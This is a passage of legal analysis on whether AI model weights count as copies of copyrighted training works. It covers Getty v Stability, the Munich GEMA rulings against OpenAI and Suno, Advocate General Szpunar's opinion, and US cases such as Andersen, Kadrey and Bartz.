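Getty accused Stability of collecting millions of its photographs from the web without permission and using them to train Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped most of its copyright case. It accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim that the model's outputs infringed its copyright, because Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced the infringing pictures.

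The remaining copyright claim concerned the weights themselves. British law forbids people to import or trade in infringing copies, even if someone else made the copies abroad. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 sets out the test in several sections:

- Section 22 applies to anyone who imports an "article" into the United Kingdom, other than for private and domestic use, without the copyright owner's permission. The article must be an "infringing copy", and the importer must know this or have reason to believe it.
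- Section 23 applies the same test to possessing or distributing such an article in the course of business.
- Section 27(3) covers articles made abroad. An imported article is an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement".
- Section 17 defines copying. It includes storing a work in any medium by electronic means, even briefly.

Section 27(3) requires a court to imagine that the article was made in Britain. Getty argued that making the weights there would have involved copyright infringement, because Stability would have had to store the photographs on servers and load them into its processors' memory to train the model. Getty said this was enough to make the weights an infringing copy, whether or not any photograph remained in the file.

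Stability replied that an "article" must be a physical object, which a download is not, and that an "infringing copy" must itself be a copy.

### An article need not be tangible

Smith rejected Stability's first answer, that an "article" must be tangible. The Act does not define "article", and the word can refer to a household article or a newspaper article, so she looked at how the Act uses it. Sections 22 and 23 refer to an article that is an infringing copy, and under section 17 a copy may be in "any medium". Electronic copies were on floppy disks and magnetic tape in 1988, but today they may be in cloud storage, which Smith treated as intangible.

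British courts generally read a statute in the light of later technology, unless Parliament clearly tied it to the conditions of its time. Smith saw no sign that Parliament had done so here. If only physical objects counted, authors would lose protection whenever people traded copies electronically, which would defeat the purpose of the Act. She also rejected the argument that nobody can "import" or "possess" something intangible. The cases Stability cited for that argument concerned shoes or other areas of law.

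This part of the judgment favours rights holders because it means downloading a file from a foreign server can count as importing an article. A weights file that did contain a copy of a protected work could therefore fall under these sections.

### An infringing copy has to be a copy

Getty lost on the second point. Smith held that the word "copy" in the section 27 definition keeps its ordinary meaning in the Act, which comes from section 17. An article whose production involved copying is not an infringing copy unless the article itself has contained a copy at some point.

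Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case in which the judge ruled that a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. Getty emphasized his remark that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made" and need not retain the copy. But Smith reasoned that the chip was an infringing copy only while it contained the data, so an article that never contains the work cannot be one.

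At paragraph 599, the judge reduced the dispute to whether an article is an infringing copy if making it involves infringing copies but it "never contains or stores those copies". At paragraph 600, she answered that it is not. Training on the photographs had changed the weights, but the finished model had never stored or reproduced any of Getty's works. The weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

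Getty had warned that developers could avoid British copyright law by training models abroad and importing them. Smith replied that if a model isn't an infringing copy, Parliament cannot have meant these sections to cover it. This assumes the interpretation Getty disputed. Getty's reading also has some support in the text, since section 27(3) concerns the making of the article and does not expressly require the article to contain a copy. Smith's reading has the advantage of giving effect to the word "copy". Otherwise, almost any product could become an infringing copy if its maker had copied something unlawfully while making it.

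She also set out what would follow if she were wrong. People in Britain had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions of times, and those downloads would count as imports. Stability would be responsible for distributing the later versions through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Stability knew that its training data included pictures with Getty's watermark and that nobody had asked the copyright owners for permission. The copyright claim over those versions therefore failed only because of how she interpreted "infringing copy".

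### How much of the finding was evidence

The finding that the weights store none of Getty's works goes further than the technical evidence. Brox showed that the weights cannot store all of the training images, and the experts agreed that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images". Neither statement rules out that the weights encode some images in another form. The experts also agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures "nearly identical" to training images, and they called these memorized images.

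Getty told the court that it did not claim the model was a copy of its works or stored any copies of them. Smith recorded at paragraph 559 that there was no evidence that the model had memorized any of the works in the case. Nobody at the trial tried to prove otherwise or challenged Brox's account of how the model learns. Smith therefore did not have to decide whether an image is "stored" in the weights if someone can recover it almost exactly from them.

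The concession was probably correct for most of Getty's photographs. The extraction experiments recovered very few images, even among the most duplicated, and a typical agency photograph probably did not have hundreds of near-duplicates in the training data. But Getty's catalogue is very large, and some of its news pictures circulate widely. Someone would have to run an extraction experiment on the most duplicated of these to find out whether the weights encode any of them. The outputs Getty originally complained about might have been relevant, but the court never ruled on them.

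The judgment is therefore weak authority against a claimant who can recover a particular work from a model. Under Smith's reasoning, a file can be an infringing copy if it contains a copy, even briefly, and the file does not have to be tangible. The claimant would still have to persuade a court that an encoding spread across millions of weights counts as storage. A Munich court accepted that argument a week after the London judgment, in a case about song lyrics and OpenAI's models, and artists suing in the United States make a similar argument about Stable Diffusion in *Andersen v. Stability AI*.

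### Getty's watermark in the outputs

Some of the pictures Stable Diffusion generated carried a version of Getty's watermark, often distorted. The experts agreed that this happened because the training data included pictures with the watermark. Users came across it without trying to. One got it after typing "photo of two girls hugging" into version 2.1, and another asked for a Japanese temple garden and reported something like Getty's grey stamp on half the results. A third found a prompt that produced the watermark of iStock, Getty's stock-photo website, on well over half of the pictures.

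Farid and Getty's lawyers also ran experiments with Getty's own captions, reworded captions and prompts such as "news photo". The table shows how many watermarked pictures from these experiments Getty relied on. It also gives Smith's conclusion about whether at least one ordinary user in Britain had probably encountered a Getty Images watermark.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Watermarked pictures from the experiments | Encountered by a user in Britain? |
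|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 19 | Yes |
| 1.3 | 16 | Yes |
| 1.4 | 22 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 16 | Yes |
| 2.1 | 22 | Yes |
| XL and 1.6 | None in 2,600 attempts | No |

The experimenters chose prompts because they were likely to produce watermarks, so the numbers do not show how often ordinary users would see one, as both experts accepted. Separate experiments produced one watermarked picture with version XL and three with version 1.6, mostly from Getty's captions or close variants. Smith did not regard those prompts as typical of real use. She concluded that Stability had probably filtered watermarked pictures out of the training data more effectively for these versions, and the company's internal messages supported this.

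Smith found that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks, based on a few example pictures from the earlier versions. She could not tell how many similar pictures the model had produced.

The watermark in these images is compatible with a finding that the weights store no copies. The prompt for the temple garden did not describe Getty's logo, so the information needed to draw it must have come from the weights. But the watermark appears on a huge number of photographs, and a model can learn it as a shared pattern without retaining any one of them. The experts explained that if the watermark had appeared on only one heavily duplicated picture, the model would have memorized the whole picture. A watermark over a new scene is therefore good evidence that Getty's pictures were in the training data, but not that the weights encode a particular photograph.

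The watermark weakens the contrast Smith drew between learned patterns and stored copies. The model learned the watermark as a pattern from its training data, and the weights encode it closely enough that some of the model's outputs infringed a trade mark. The important question is how specific a pattern is, as Cooper and Grimmelmann argue about text. However, Getty's claim that the weights were an infringing copy concerned its photographs and films, not the design of its watermark.

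### The appeal

On 16 December 2025, in the High Court's further judgment in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She thought the appeal had a real prospect of success because it raised a pure question of law "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Her second reason was that no court had considered the point before, and the answer could have far-reaching effects on AI models and software generally. She allowed all of Getty's grounds of appeal without deciding whether each was strong enough on its own.

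Smith refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. Most of its grounds challenged her assessment of the evidence, and she saw no real prospect that a higher court would overturn it.

She also dismissed Getty's abandoned claims about training and outputs, but wanted the order to make clear that the court had never decided them. The law firm CMS reports that the order, sealed on 5 January 2026, describes them as "fought to closing submissions and then abandoned". Nobody can therefore cite the case as a ruling that training on copyrighted photographs is lawful in Britain, or that Stable Diffusion's outputs do not infringe copyright.

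In 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that Getty was about to put its case to the Court of Appeal. Smith's decision stands until that court rules.

The appeal is unlikely to settle whether the weights contain any photographs, because Getty's argument does not depend on it. If Getty wins, a developer could be liable for distributing a model in Britain even if nobody can recover a work from the weights. If Stability wins, future claimants would need evidence that the weights contain a copy of their work.

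Even if Getty won, the ruling would not cover every model. Getty accepted that people who used Stable Diffusion through DreamStudio, Stability's own website, had not imported anything, because the weights stayed on servers outside the United Kingdom. The same would apply to a chatbot that people in Britain use online while its weights stay abroad.

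## The Munich judgments against OpenAI and Suno

In two judgments, the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht, or LG, München I) held that a model's weights can contain copies of protected works. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, brought both cases. On 11 November 2025 it won against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, a week after the London court found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's photographs. On 31 July 2026 it won against the American music generator Suno over six compositions. The same chamber decided both cases, so the second judgment does not independently support the first.

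### Nine lyrics and a few simple questions

The OpenAI case concerned ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The nine songs included Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics of all nine songs, according to the official text, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

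GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" or "What is the chorus of [song title]?" and then asked for the first and second verses. With GPT-4o, they used customized versions whose instructions described the chatbot as an expert that knows all song lyrics and can reproduce them correctly and completely. ChatGPT did not search the web, and the prompts contained none of the lyrics apart from the titles, so the words had to come from the weights.

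The answers were altered versions of the lyrics. OpenAI said that nearly all of them were hallucinations, or text the model had made up, and not regurgitation. GEMA replied that the models held the complete, correct lyrics and that random sampling had introduced the errors. The court found the lyrics clearly recognizable in the answers. It inferred that the weights contained them because OpenAI had trained on them, very simple questions were enough to produce them, and they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court cited Cooper and Grimmelmann on the last point.

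OpenAI also argued that GEMA had provoked the answers by trying its prompts repeatedly and giving the chatbot the role of an expert. To show how a user can steer a model, OpenAI submitted a prompt of 13 riddles whose answers ChatGPT had to join into one sentence. The answers included another word for "without breath", the product of six times six, and the surname of the goalkeeper Manuel who won the 2014 World Cup with Germany (Neuer, also German for "new"). The resulting sentence combined lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad", two of the songs in the case.

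This example helped GEMA more than OpenAI. The riddles specify every word of the output, so the information is in the prompt, as it is in the measuring instructions for Cowen's toothpick, but GEMA's questions specified only a title. Telling a chatbot it is an expert may make it more likely to recite lyrics, but does not supply the words. GEMA had also given the court further answers for all nine songs, obtained with similar questions, including requests for the guitar chords.

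OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, which matters for later cases. The court accepted a simple comparison of lyrics and outputs where the training data is known. Otherwise, it said, researchers examine how confident the model is in its output, using measures such as perplexity. A claimant whose work a developer denies having used may therefore need more than screenshots of outputs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), a note published by the Council of Europe, goes further than the court and describes the comparison as sufficient even without knowledge of the training data.

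The court wrote that training had taken the lyrics over "completely" into the weights, but answers that altered the lyrics don't establish that. GEMA may have been right that sampling caused the errors, or the models may have memorized only parts of a song and filled the gaps with plausible lines. In the second case, no decoding method would recover the full text. The token probabilities that OpenAI's API can return would have helped to tell these explanations apart. The result did not depend on which one was correct, since copying part of a work can also infringe copyright.

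### Probability values as a copy

The EU's copyright directive of 2001 gives authors control over "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". The Court of Justice of the European Union, the final interpreter of the directive, reads this broadly and has applied the reproduction right to fragments of a broadcast that exist briefly in a satellite decoder's memory. To identify a reproduction, German courts ask whether something fixes the work physically and whether people can perceive the work from it, directly or with technical help.

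OpenAI denied that its models met the first condition. It said that no identifiable set of data in the model embodies the lyrics, and that no parameter or group of parameters represents a particular text. It also argued that the model contains no probabilities, because they arise only when it processes a prompt.

LG München I replied that the form of storage does not matter. It was enough that training had enabled the model to generate statistically probable token sequences that recognizably reproduce the lyrics. The Court of Justice treats saving a song as an MP3 file as reproduction, even though the format discards much of the original sound. The Munich court also compared the weights to a progressive JPEG, which stores a rough version of a picture first and then successive refinements. Information about any one part of the picture is therefore scattered through the file, but the file is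 still a copy.

These comparisons support less than they seem to, but enough for this case. Sag objects to the MP3 comparison because language models memorize works unevenly. That would be a good answer to a claim about everything in the training data, but GEMA's claim concerned nine lyrics that had appeared in the output. The JPEG comparison is weaker in another respect. All the scattered data in a JPEG belongs to one picture, whereas the localization experiments found that weights needed for one passage usually help produce other text too, although the lyrics can still be recovered.

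OpenAI is right that the file contains no list of probable next words, but the weights and the prompt together determine those probabilities. Similarly, a program has to calculate a JPEG's pixel colours each time someone opens the picture, because the file does not list them.

The court left open how memorization works. It did not think it mattered whether the model is described as storing the lyrics or, as OpenAI preferred, as having parameters that "reflect" what it learned from the whole dataset. Future research on where memorized text is located in a network is therefore unlikely to undermine the ruling, unless it shows that the text came from somewhere else.

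GEMA easily met the second condition, perceptibility, because anyone with a chatbot account could ask for the lyrics and read them. The court also said that a work can be reproduced in a model even if perceiving it requires special knowledge or full access to the weights, though it acknowledged that a leading commentary disagrees. Under the court's view, the weights would still be a copy even if a filter blocked every recitation. The small image classifiers from which Haim and colleagues recovered training pictures could also count as copies, although they never output a picture.

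### Objections to the reasoning

The legal scholars Leistner and Antoine, in an article in *GRUR International* (2025), cited decisions of the Court of Justice that might support a stricter test, under which a copy must be clearly delimited. The Munich court answered that these decisions do not concern copying. In the main one, the Court of Justice held that the taste of a spreadable cheese cannot be a protected work, because taste is subjective and the authorities must be able to identify clearly what is protected. In the Munich case, nobody doubted that the nine lyrics were works, and their wording is precise.

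That answers the cheese argument, but a delimitation test also serves to tell a copy from an influence, since almost every text in the training data changes the weights slightly. In practice, the court relied on the output and treated the weights as containing the lyrics if a simple request produces them in recognizable form and neither chance nor the prompt can explain them. The court added that simple prompts only serve to prove memorization and are not a condition for it. A text that takes an elaborate prompt to extract could therefore still be in the model, but the claimant would have to show that the prompt did not supply it. The court's test is close to the second sense of "contain", an encoding from which a decoder can recover the work.

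In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the court treated "incidental memorization and temporary copies inherent in model training" as infringement. In Wyczik's view, the court made the possibility of reconstructing a work enough for infringement, even without a physical copy in the model. The objection about temporary copies misdescribes the judgment, because the court said that EU law permits the copies a developer makes while preparing training data and that GEMA had not sued over them. The court also found a physical fixation in the parameters.

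The rest of Wyczik's objection is harder to dismiss. The court used the model's ability to generate the lyrics as both its evidence for a fixation and its test for one. Someone who thinks a copy must be more than a capacity to produce the work will find this circular. But an encrypted file raises the same problem, since it looks like noise until someone with the key recovers the document. The model's capacity must have a physical basis, and once the prompt and chance are excluded, the weights are the only candidate.

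### The exception for text and data mining

EU law allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. Article 4 of a 2019 copyright directive created this exception, and section 44b of the German Copyright Act puts it into national law. GEMA had published an opt-out on its website, which OpenAI called invalid, partly because it was not machine-readable. The court did not have to decide whether the opt-out was valid, because it held that the exception does not cover memorized copies.

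It divided the use of works in AI into three phases:

1. The developer collects works and converts them into a machine-readable format.
2. The developer trains the model on this material.
3. People use the trained model by entering prompts and receiving outputs.

The exception covers the copies made in the first phase. These copies only prepare for an automated analysis, which extracts information that copyright does not protect, such as rules of syntax, common expressions and the relationships between words. Because authors lose nothing they are entitled to sell, the law gives them no payment.

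If the lyrics end up in the weights during the second phase, training has made a further copy. Article 4 applies only to copies made for the purposes of text and data mining, and a memorized song does not help with any later analysis. OpenAI had said that its models were not designed to reproduce training data, and the court replied that an unintended copy cannot have been made for the purpose of mining.

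OpenAI argued that lawmakers had wanted the exception to cover AI training and must therefore have meant it to cover whatever copies training produces. The court agreed that lawmakers had wanted to cover training. The European Commission had discussed the use of data for training AI in 2018, and the German government's explanation of section 44b names machine learning. But the court found the wording of Article 4 too clear to be read as covering every copy that training produces. It also refused to apply the exception by analogy, because authors would then bear the whole risk of memorization without payment, even though developers create that risk.

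In the most far-reaching sentence of this part of the judgment, the court wrote that if the state of the art does not allow developers to prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. OpenAI had told the court that it could not completely prevent its models from generating training data, and that "unlearning" a specific text was not possible at the current state of research. The unlearning experiments largely support the second statement. A strict reading of the court's sentence would make the exception useless for large language models.

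The extraction experiments suggest a less drastic reading, because memorization is uneven and depends heavily on duplication. A developer can lower the risk by removing duplicates but cannot guarantee that it is zero. A rule that treats only the memorized works as infringements would fit these findings better than one that makes all training unlawful because some memorization is unavoidable. The order against OpenAI follows the narrower rule, since it covers only the nine lyrics.

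The court also rejected OpenAI's other defences. It held that OpenAI did not qualify for the separate exception for research organizations, and that the lyrics were not an incidental part of a larger work, because a training dataset is not a work. OpenAI also argued that songwriters had consented by letting their lyrics appear on the web without technical barriers. The court answered that people who publish lyrics did not have to expect them to be used for training, especially in a way that copies them into the model, and it cited OpenAI's own description of regurgitation as a "rare bug".

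The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, to disclose its revenue from them and to pay damages. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because users who ask such simple questions do not control the answers. It dismissed only the claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

### Suno and the six compositions

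The second case was about music. In "Atemlos durch die Nacht", for example, GEMA now claimed the melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement, not the words. The other pieces were "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had obtained the recordings by bypassing YouTube's download protection, and all six were in its training data.

Suno's system combines a transformer with a diffusion model. According to LG München I (2026), recordings are prepared for training by cutting them into slices of about 10 to 50 milliseconds and turning each slice into a token that records features such as loudness and timbre. The process is designed to discard detail. The finished model contains no audio files, so "Rasputin" cannot be played directly from the weights.

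GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics of each song, its title and a style, such as "Disco, late 70s" for "Rasputin". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered each song's prompt between 4 and 176 times, and the generator produced two recordings each time. GEMA then chose one recording per song as evidence.

GEMA attributed the variation between recordings to random choices made outside the neural networks. The networks are deterministic, so the same input and internal state always produce the same next-token probabilities, or the same estimate of the noise in a recording. The court set this out among the facts of the case, before the parties' disputed claims.

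A model that gives a different result each time can still have stored training data, despite a common defence to the contrary. The network is deterministic, and its results vary because the system draws at random from fixed probabilities, much as in Cooper and Grimmelmann's jukebox. But determinism is not evidence of memorization, because a network never trained on "Rasputin" would also assign some fixed probability to producing the melody. The relevant evidence is how high that probability is.

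The court found that the model had memorized all six works. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the court held that a model memorizes a work when its parameters take over at least part of the content, beyond the patterns and correlations a model normally extracts. It did not require an exact copy, because audio models discard detail by design. The test depends on which parts of the work the model has taken over, not how much. This test is looser than the "complete" takeover test in the OpenAI judgment and fits the evidence in both cases better.

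Suno also argued that its model was too small to hold its training data. The court replied that GEMA claimed only that the model stored these six works, not all the training data, and that research links memorization to how often a work appears in the data. The court's reasoning is consistent with the capacity calculations for language and image models.

The judges compared the recordings by ear at the hearing and considered opinions from experts hired by each side, according to *KI-Flash* (2026), a report by the German law firm SKW Schwarz. They refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert on whether the six works were original enough for copyright, because the judges themselves belonged to the musically informed public. Judges can reasonably decide by ear that two melodies sound alike, but they need an experiment or a calculation to determine how often a generator never trained on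 the song would produce the same melody.

### One match in 176 prompts

The number of prompts used for "Atemlos", 176, does not by itself show how often the model succeeded. Each prompt produced two recordings, so if only one recording matched, the success rate was 1 in 352, or about 0.3%. But GEMA said that other recordings also infringed its rights and that it had chosen the most striking one. If nearly all the recordings infringed, the success rate was close to 100%.

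Even 0.3% would not be too low for memorization, since the Llama study's threshold was 0.1%. But that study required an exact match of 50 tokens, and the team had checked the threshold against books the model had never seen. Musical resemblance is a less precise standard, and picking the best of 352 recordings makes a chance resemblance more likely.

The missing number is q, the probability that a generator never trained on the song would produce an equally close match in a single recording from the same prompt. The chance of at least one such match in n independent recordings is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, as with repeated attempts to extract a text.

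For illustration, we can assume that such a generator has a 50% chance of predicting each note correctly from the notes before it. It would then reproduce a particular run of eight notes once in 256 recordings, and a run of 30 notes about once in a billion. The table applies these figures to the numbers of prompts in the judgment.

| Song | Identical prompts | Recordings | Chance of matching 8 notes by luck | Chance of matching 30 notes by luck |
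|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 | 75% | 1 in 3 million |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 | 62% | 1 in 4 million |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 | 10% | 1 in 38 million |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 | 9% | 1 in 45 million |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 | 6% | 1 in 67 million |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 | 8 | 3% | 1 in 134 million |

The length and distinctiveness of the match therefore matter much more than the number of prompts. A lucky match would be likely in 352 attempts if the recording of "Atemlos" shared only a short phrase with the original, but luck could not plausibly explain a recording that followed the tune through a whole verse, even after thousands of attempts. The songs that needed few prompts are better evidence than "Atemlos" in any case. Under the eight-note assumption, the chance of matching all six songs by luck would be about 1 in 120,000, provided GEMA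 did not try many other songs and leave out the failures.

The lyrics in the prompt are a plausible source for part of the rhythm and structure, which makes the calculation less favourable to GEMA. They fix the syllable count and the stresses, and they show which lines repeat. A composer given the same words and told to write 1970s disco might arrive at a similar rhythm without knowing the song. GEMA conceded that lyrics influence the stress of the syllables, but said this left the model plenty of creative freedom.

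Lyrics do not specify pitches, and many melodies fit the same verse, so the lyrics in the prompt are not a plausible source for the tune. They probably work like the caption that made Stable Diffusion produce the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, in that they identify the item and the model supplies it. SKW Schwarz reports that the judges found the recordings closely similar to the originals, in works whose melody and harmony were at issue. If the similarity extended over whole choruses, the finding of memorization is well supported for the songs with few prompts and probably correct for "Atemlos".

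A control experiment would make the argument much stronger. Someone could enter the lyrics, titles and styles of songs released after Suno collected its data, generate 352 recordings of each, and ask listeners who don't know the test's purpose to identify any original melodies. If matches turned up about as often as for "Atemlos", the matches for that song would no longer count as evidence.

GEMA did lose one claim because of the high number of prompts. Under EU law, making a work available to the public requires that people can access it at a time they choose. According to SKW Schwarz, the court did not consider this sufficiently established, because some recordings had taken up to 176 identical prompts. Someone who has to repeat a prompt until the song appears does not choose when to hear it. GEMA won instead under the broader right of communication to the public, which does not have this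 requirement.

The two findings are consistent because access depends on what a user can count on getting, while memorization concerns the state of the weights. The same judges had already said in the OpenAI judgment that a copy can exist even if the work is hard to perceive. But the court evidently did not think GEMA's statement about further infringing recordings proved reliable access. It is therefore safer to assume, when assessing the memorization finding, that matches were rare, at least for "Atemlos" and "Big in Japan".

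### Servers in Germany

Suno trained its model in the United States, so the court applied American law to that training. It rejected Suno's fair use defence and distinguished the American rulings on which such defences rely. German law governed the finished model because copies of it were on servers in Germany, which Suno used to reduce delay for nearby users. The order forbids Suno to store the six works there "in the form of parameters or other data structures". OpenAI also ran its models on a server in Germany, among other European locations.

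Whether weights contain copies matters partly because a songwriter in Germany may have no claim under German law over training that took place in California, but can object to a copy that arrives in Germany inside the model. Getty tried to use British import rules to challenge training abroad and failed because it did not claim that the weights contained its photographs. GEMA made that claim and had outputs to support it. A developer might avoid the order on storage by keeping the weights on foreign servers, but it would still face the separate findings that the outputs infringe copyright.

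### Advocate General Szpunar's opinion

The Munich court refused to refer either case to the Court of Justice because it considered the meaning of reproduction settled and the exception clearly inapplicable. A Hungarian court had already asked the Court of Justice about AI training in another case, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, which runs news websites in Hungary, accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini models and of reproducing them in the Gemini chatbot's answers.

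Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union on how to decide cases, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised it to decline to answer the two questions about training because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also reasoned that the case rests on press publishers' special right over the online use of their publications, and that training is not an online use.

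The questions Szpunar wants the Court to answer concern a chatbot that looks up articles on the web while composing a reply. Retrieving and reusing articles this way can infringe the publishers' right. This is irrelevant to whether the weights contain training data, because the chatbot gets the text from the web page.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) nevertheless discusses training at length. Szpunar calls the questions hypothetical and warns that some of his views on them are provisional. He titles one part with the statement that using protected works for training "involves acts of reproduction". There he discusses "The trained model in itself" separately from training and the stages before it, much as the Munich court separated the copies made for analysis from those that remain in the model. The Court can decide the case without adopting or rejecting any conclusion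 he reaches about the model.

His view of the exception for text and data mining is more favourable to developers. He thinks it usually permits training on protected works (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). One limit is that developers need lawful access to the works, so they may not collect them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

This does not necessarily contradict the Munich judgments. The Munich court also accepted that the exception applies to AI training and objected only to copies that stay in the weights. The two positions conflict if "training" includes those copies. A court that follows Szpunar would still have to decide whether a song remaining in the finished model was copied for the purposes of mining or was a by-product that the exception does not cover. The Munich court had relied on his 2018 opinion in a music sampling case for its definition of a reproduction.

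### Where the appeals stand

OpenAI's case is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich (6 U 3662/25 e), and the law firm Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* also lists it as pending there. The Suno judgment was not final either when SKW Schwarz reported on it in August 2026. In both cases, GEMA can enforce the main orders in the meantime if it deposits security. The court set this at €200,000 for each of the two prohibitions against OpenAI.

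The Court of Justice is not bound by Szpunar's opinion, although it often follows its advocates general. If it declines to answer the questions about training, *Like Company* will leave open whether weights can be a reproduction under EU law. The appeal court in Munich could then decide that question itself or refer it to the Court of Justice, this time in a case where nobody disputes that the works were in the training data.

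## American courts and the question whether a model is a copy

As of about August 2026, no American court had decided whether a model's weights can be a copy of the works they memorized, according to Lemley and Cooper. More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright were pending. Most concerned the copies developers made to train models, and a growing number concerned outputs. Judges had commented on the model itself in a few cases, but only at an early stage or based on an assumption.

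### The statutory definition

Section 101 of the Copyright Act (Title 17 of the U.S. Code) defines "copies" as "material objects" in which a work is fixed "by any method now known ...". People must be able to perceive, reproduce or communicate the work from the object, with a machine if necessary. A work counts as fixed if its embodiment is stable enough to allow this for a period of "more than transitory duration". The table applies this definition to a weights file.

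| Words of the definition | Does a weights file meet them? |
|---|---|
| "material objects" | Yes. The object is the disk or server that holds the file. |
| "any method now known or later developed" | Yes. The storage format does not matter. |
| "with the aid of a machine or device" | Yes, if software can generate the work from the weights. |
| "more than transitory duration" | Yes. The weights stay the same until someone trains the model further. |
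| "a work is fixed" | Disputed. The weights may embody the work or only a means of producing it. |
| "can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated" | Disputed for works that rarely come out. The definition sets no minimum probability. |

Earlier disputes about computers were mostly about how long data was stored. In 1993, an appeals court held that a program loaded into a computer's working memory was a copy. In 2008, another held that a television stream was not fixed in a buffer that kept each piece for at most 1.2 seconds. Weights last far longer than data in working memory or a buffer, so these cases don't help much with the disputed rows.

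The definition is also flawed because it describes a fixed work as one embodied "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, an unauthorized copy would not be a copy. Courts have always ignored this authorization requirement. Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges cannot rely on the wording alone and may have to consider the law's purpose.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists is suing Stability AI and other companies over Stable Diffusion. Judge William Orrick has ruled twice on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so neither ruling is a finding about what the weights contain.

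In 2023, Judge Orrick allowed the artists' direct infringement claim against Stability to proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023) explains that they had alleged the company acquired their pictures, trained on them and stored them in the model as compressed copies. But Orrick rejected the claim that Midjourney and DeviantArt infringed by distributing Stable Diffusion. According to Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, the complaint did not make clear to him whether "compressed copies" meant actual image files or algorithms that could reconstruct the images.

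After the artists amended their complaint, Orrick let the claim against DeviantArt go ahead in August 2024, although the company had only used the model, not trained it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* quotes his reasoning that even if Stable Diffusion contained the works only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", this was "not an impediment to the claim at this juncture".

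Runway, another defendant, asked the judge to reject the theory that Stable Diffusion 1.5 is itself an infringing copy. JD Supra's *Andersen v. Stability AI* reports that he saw no need to rule on it, because the claim about training was enough for the case to proceed. He added that the theory depends on facts the artists have yet to prove. That may be difficult, because the artists would need evidence about their own pictures, and the extraction experiments recovered about a hundred images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, nearly all of them heavily duplicated in the training data.

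### Kadrey v. Meta

Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta over its Llama models. They first argued that Llama could not function without information extracted from their books, and was therefore an infringing derivative work, a category that includes translations and film versions. In November 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria called this argument "nonsensical".

American courts treat something as an infringing derivative work only if it is substantially similar to the original. Judge Chhabria took the comparison literally. The blog post *the rare bug is an existential threat* quotes his reaction to the idea of putting Llama next to Silverman's book and calling them similar: "That makes my head explode". But the data on a disk that holds an e-book doesn't look like a book either. More importantly, the complaint did not allege that Llama could output copies of the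 books, as the U.S. Copyright Office points out. Chhabria therefore rejected the claim that training alone makes a model infringing, but he did not consider a model from which someone can extract a book.

In June 2025, Judge Chhabria held that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. To decide whether this American defence applies, courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. He stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence about the market. According to the judgment, even prompts designed to make Llama recite its training data produced no more than about 50 words from any of their books.

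The book study by Cooper and colleagues also found that hardly any of Kadrey's own novel, *Sandman Slim*, was extractable. Llama 3.1 70B had learned something about the novel but could not reproduce it. When Lemley and Cooper gave the model the first few sentences, it continued with a different story but correctly named the narrator, James Stark, whose name was not in the prompt.

However, the figure of 50 words is a poor guide to the other plaintiffs' books. The same model had memorized substantial parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of those plaintiffs. The experts in the case may have found less because of the books, models or prompts they used. A search for long outputs may also miss passages that a calculation of extraction probability would find.

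### Bartz v. Anthropic

Two days before the *Kadrey* ruling, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train the models behind its chatbot Claude was fair use. The authors argued that the models retained compressed copies of their books, and Alsup assumed this was true without deciding it. But the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given users an infringing copy, and he noted that the case would be different if it had.

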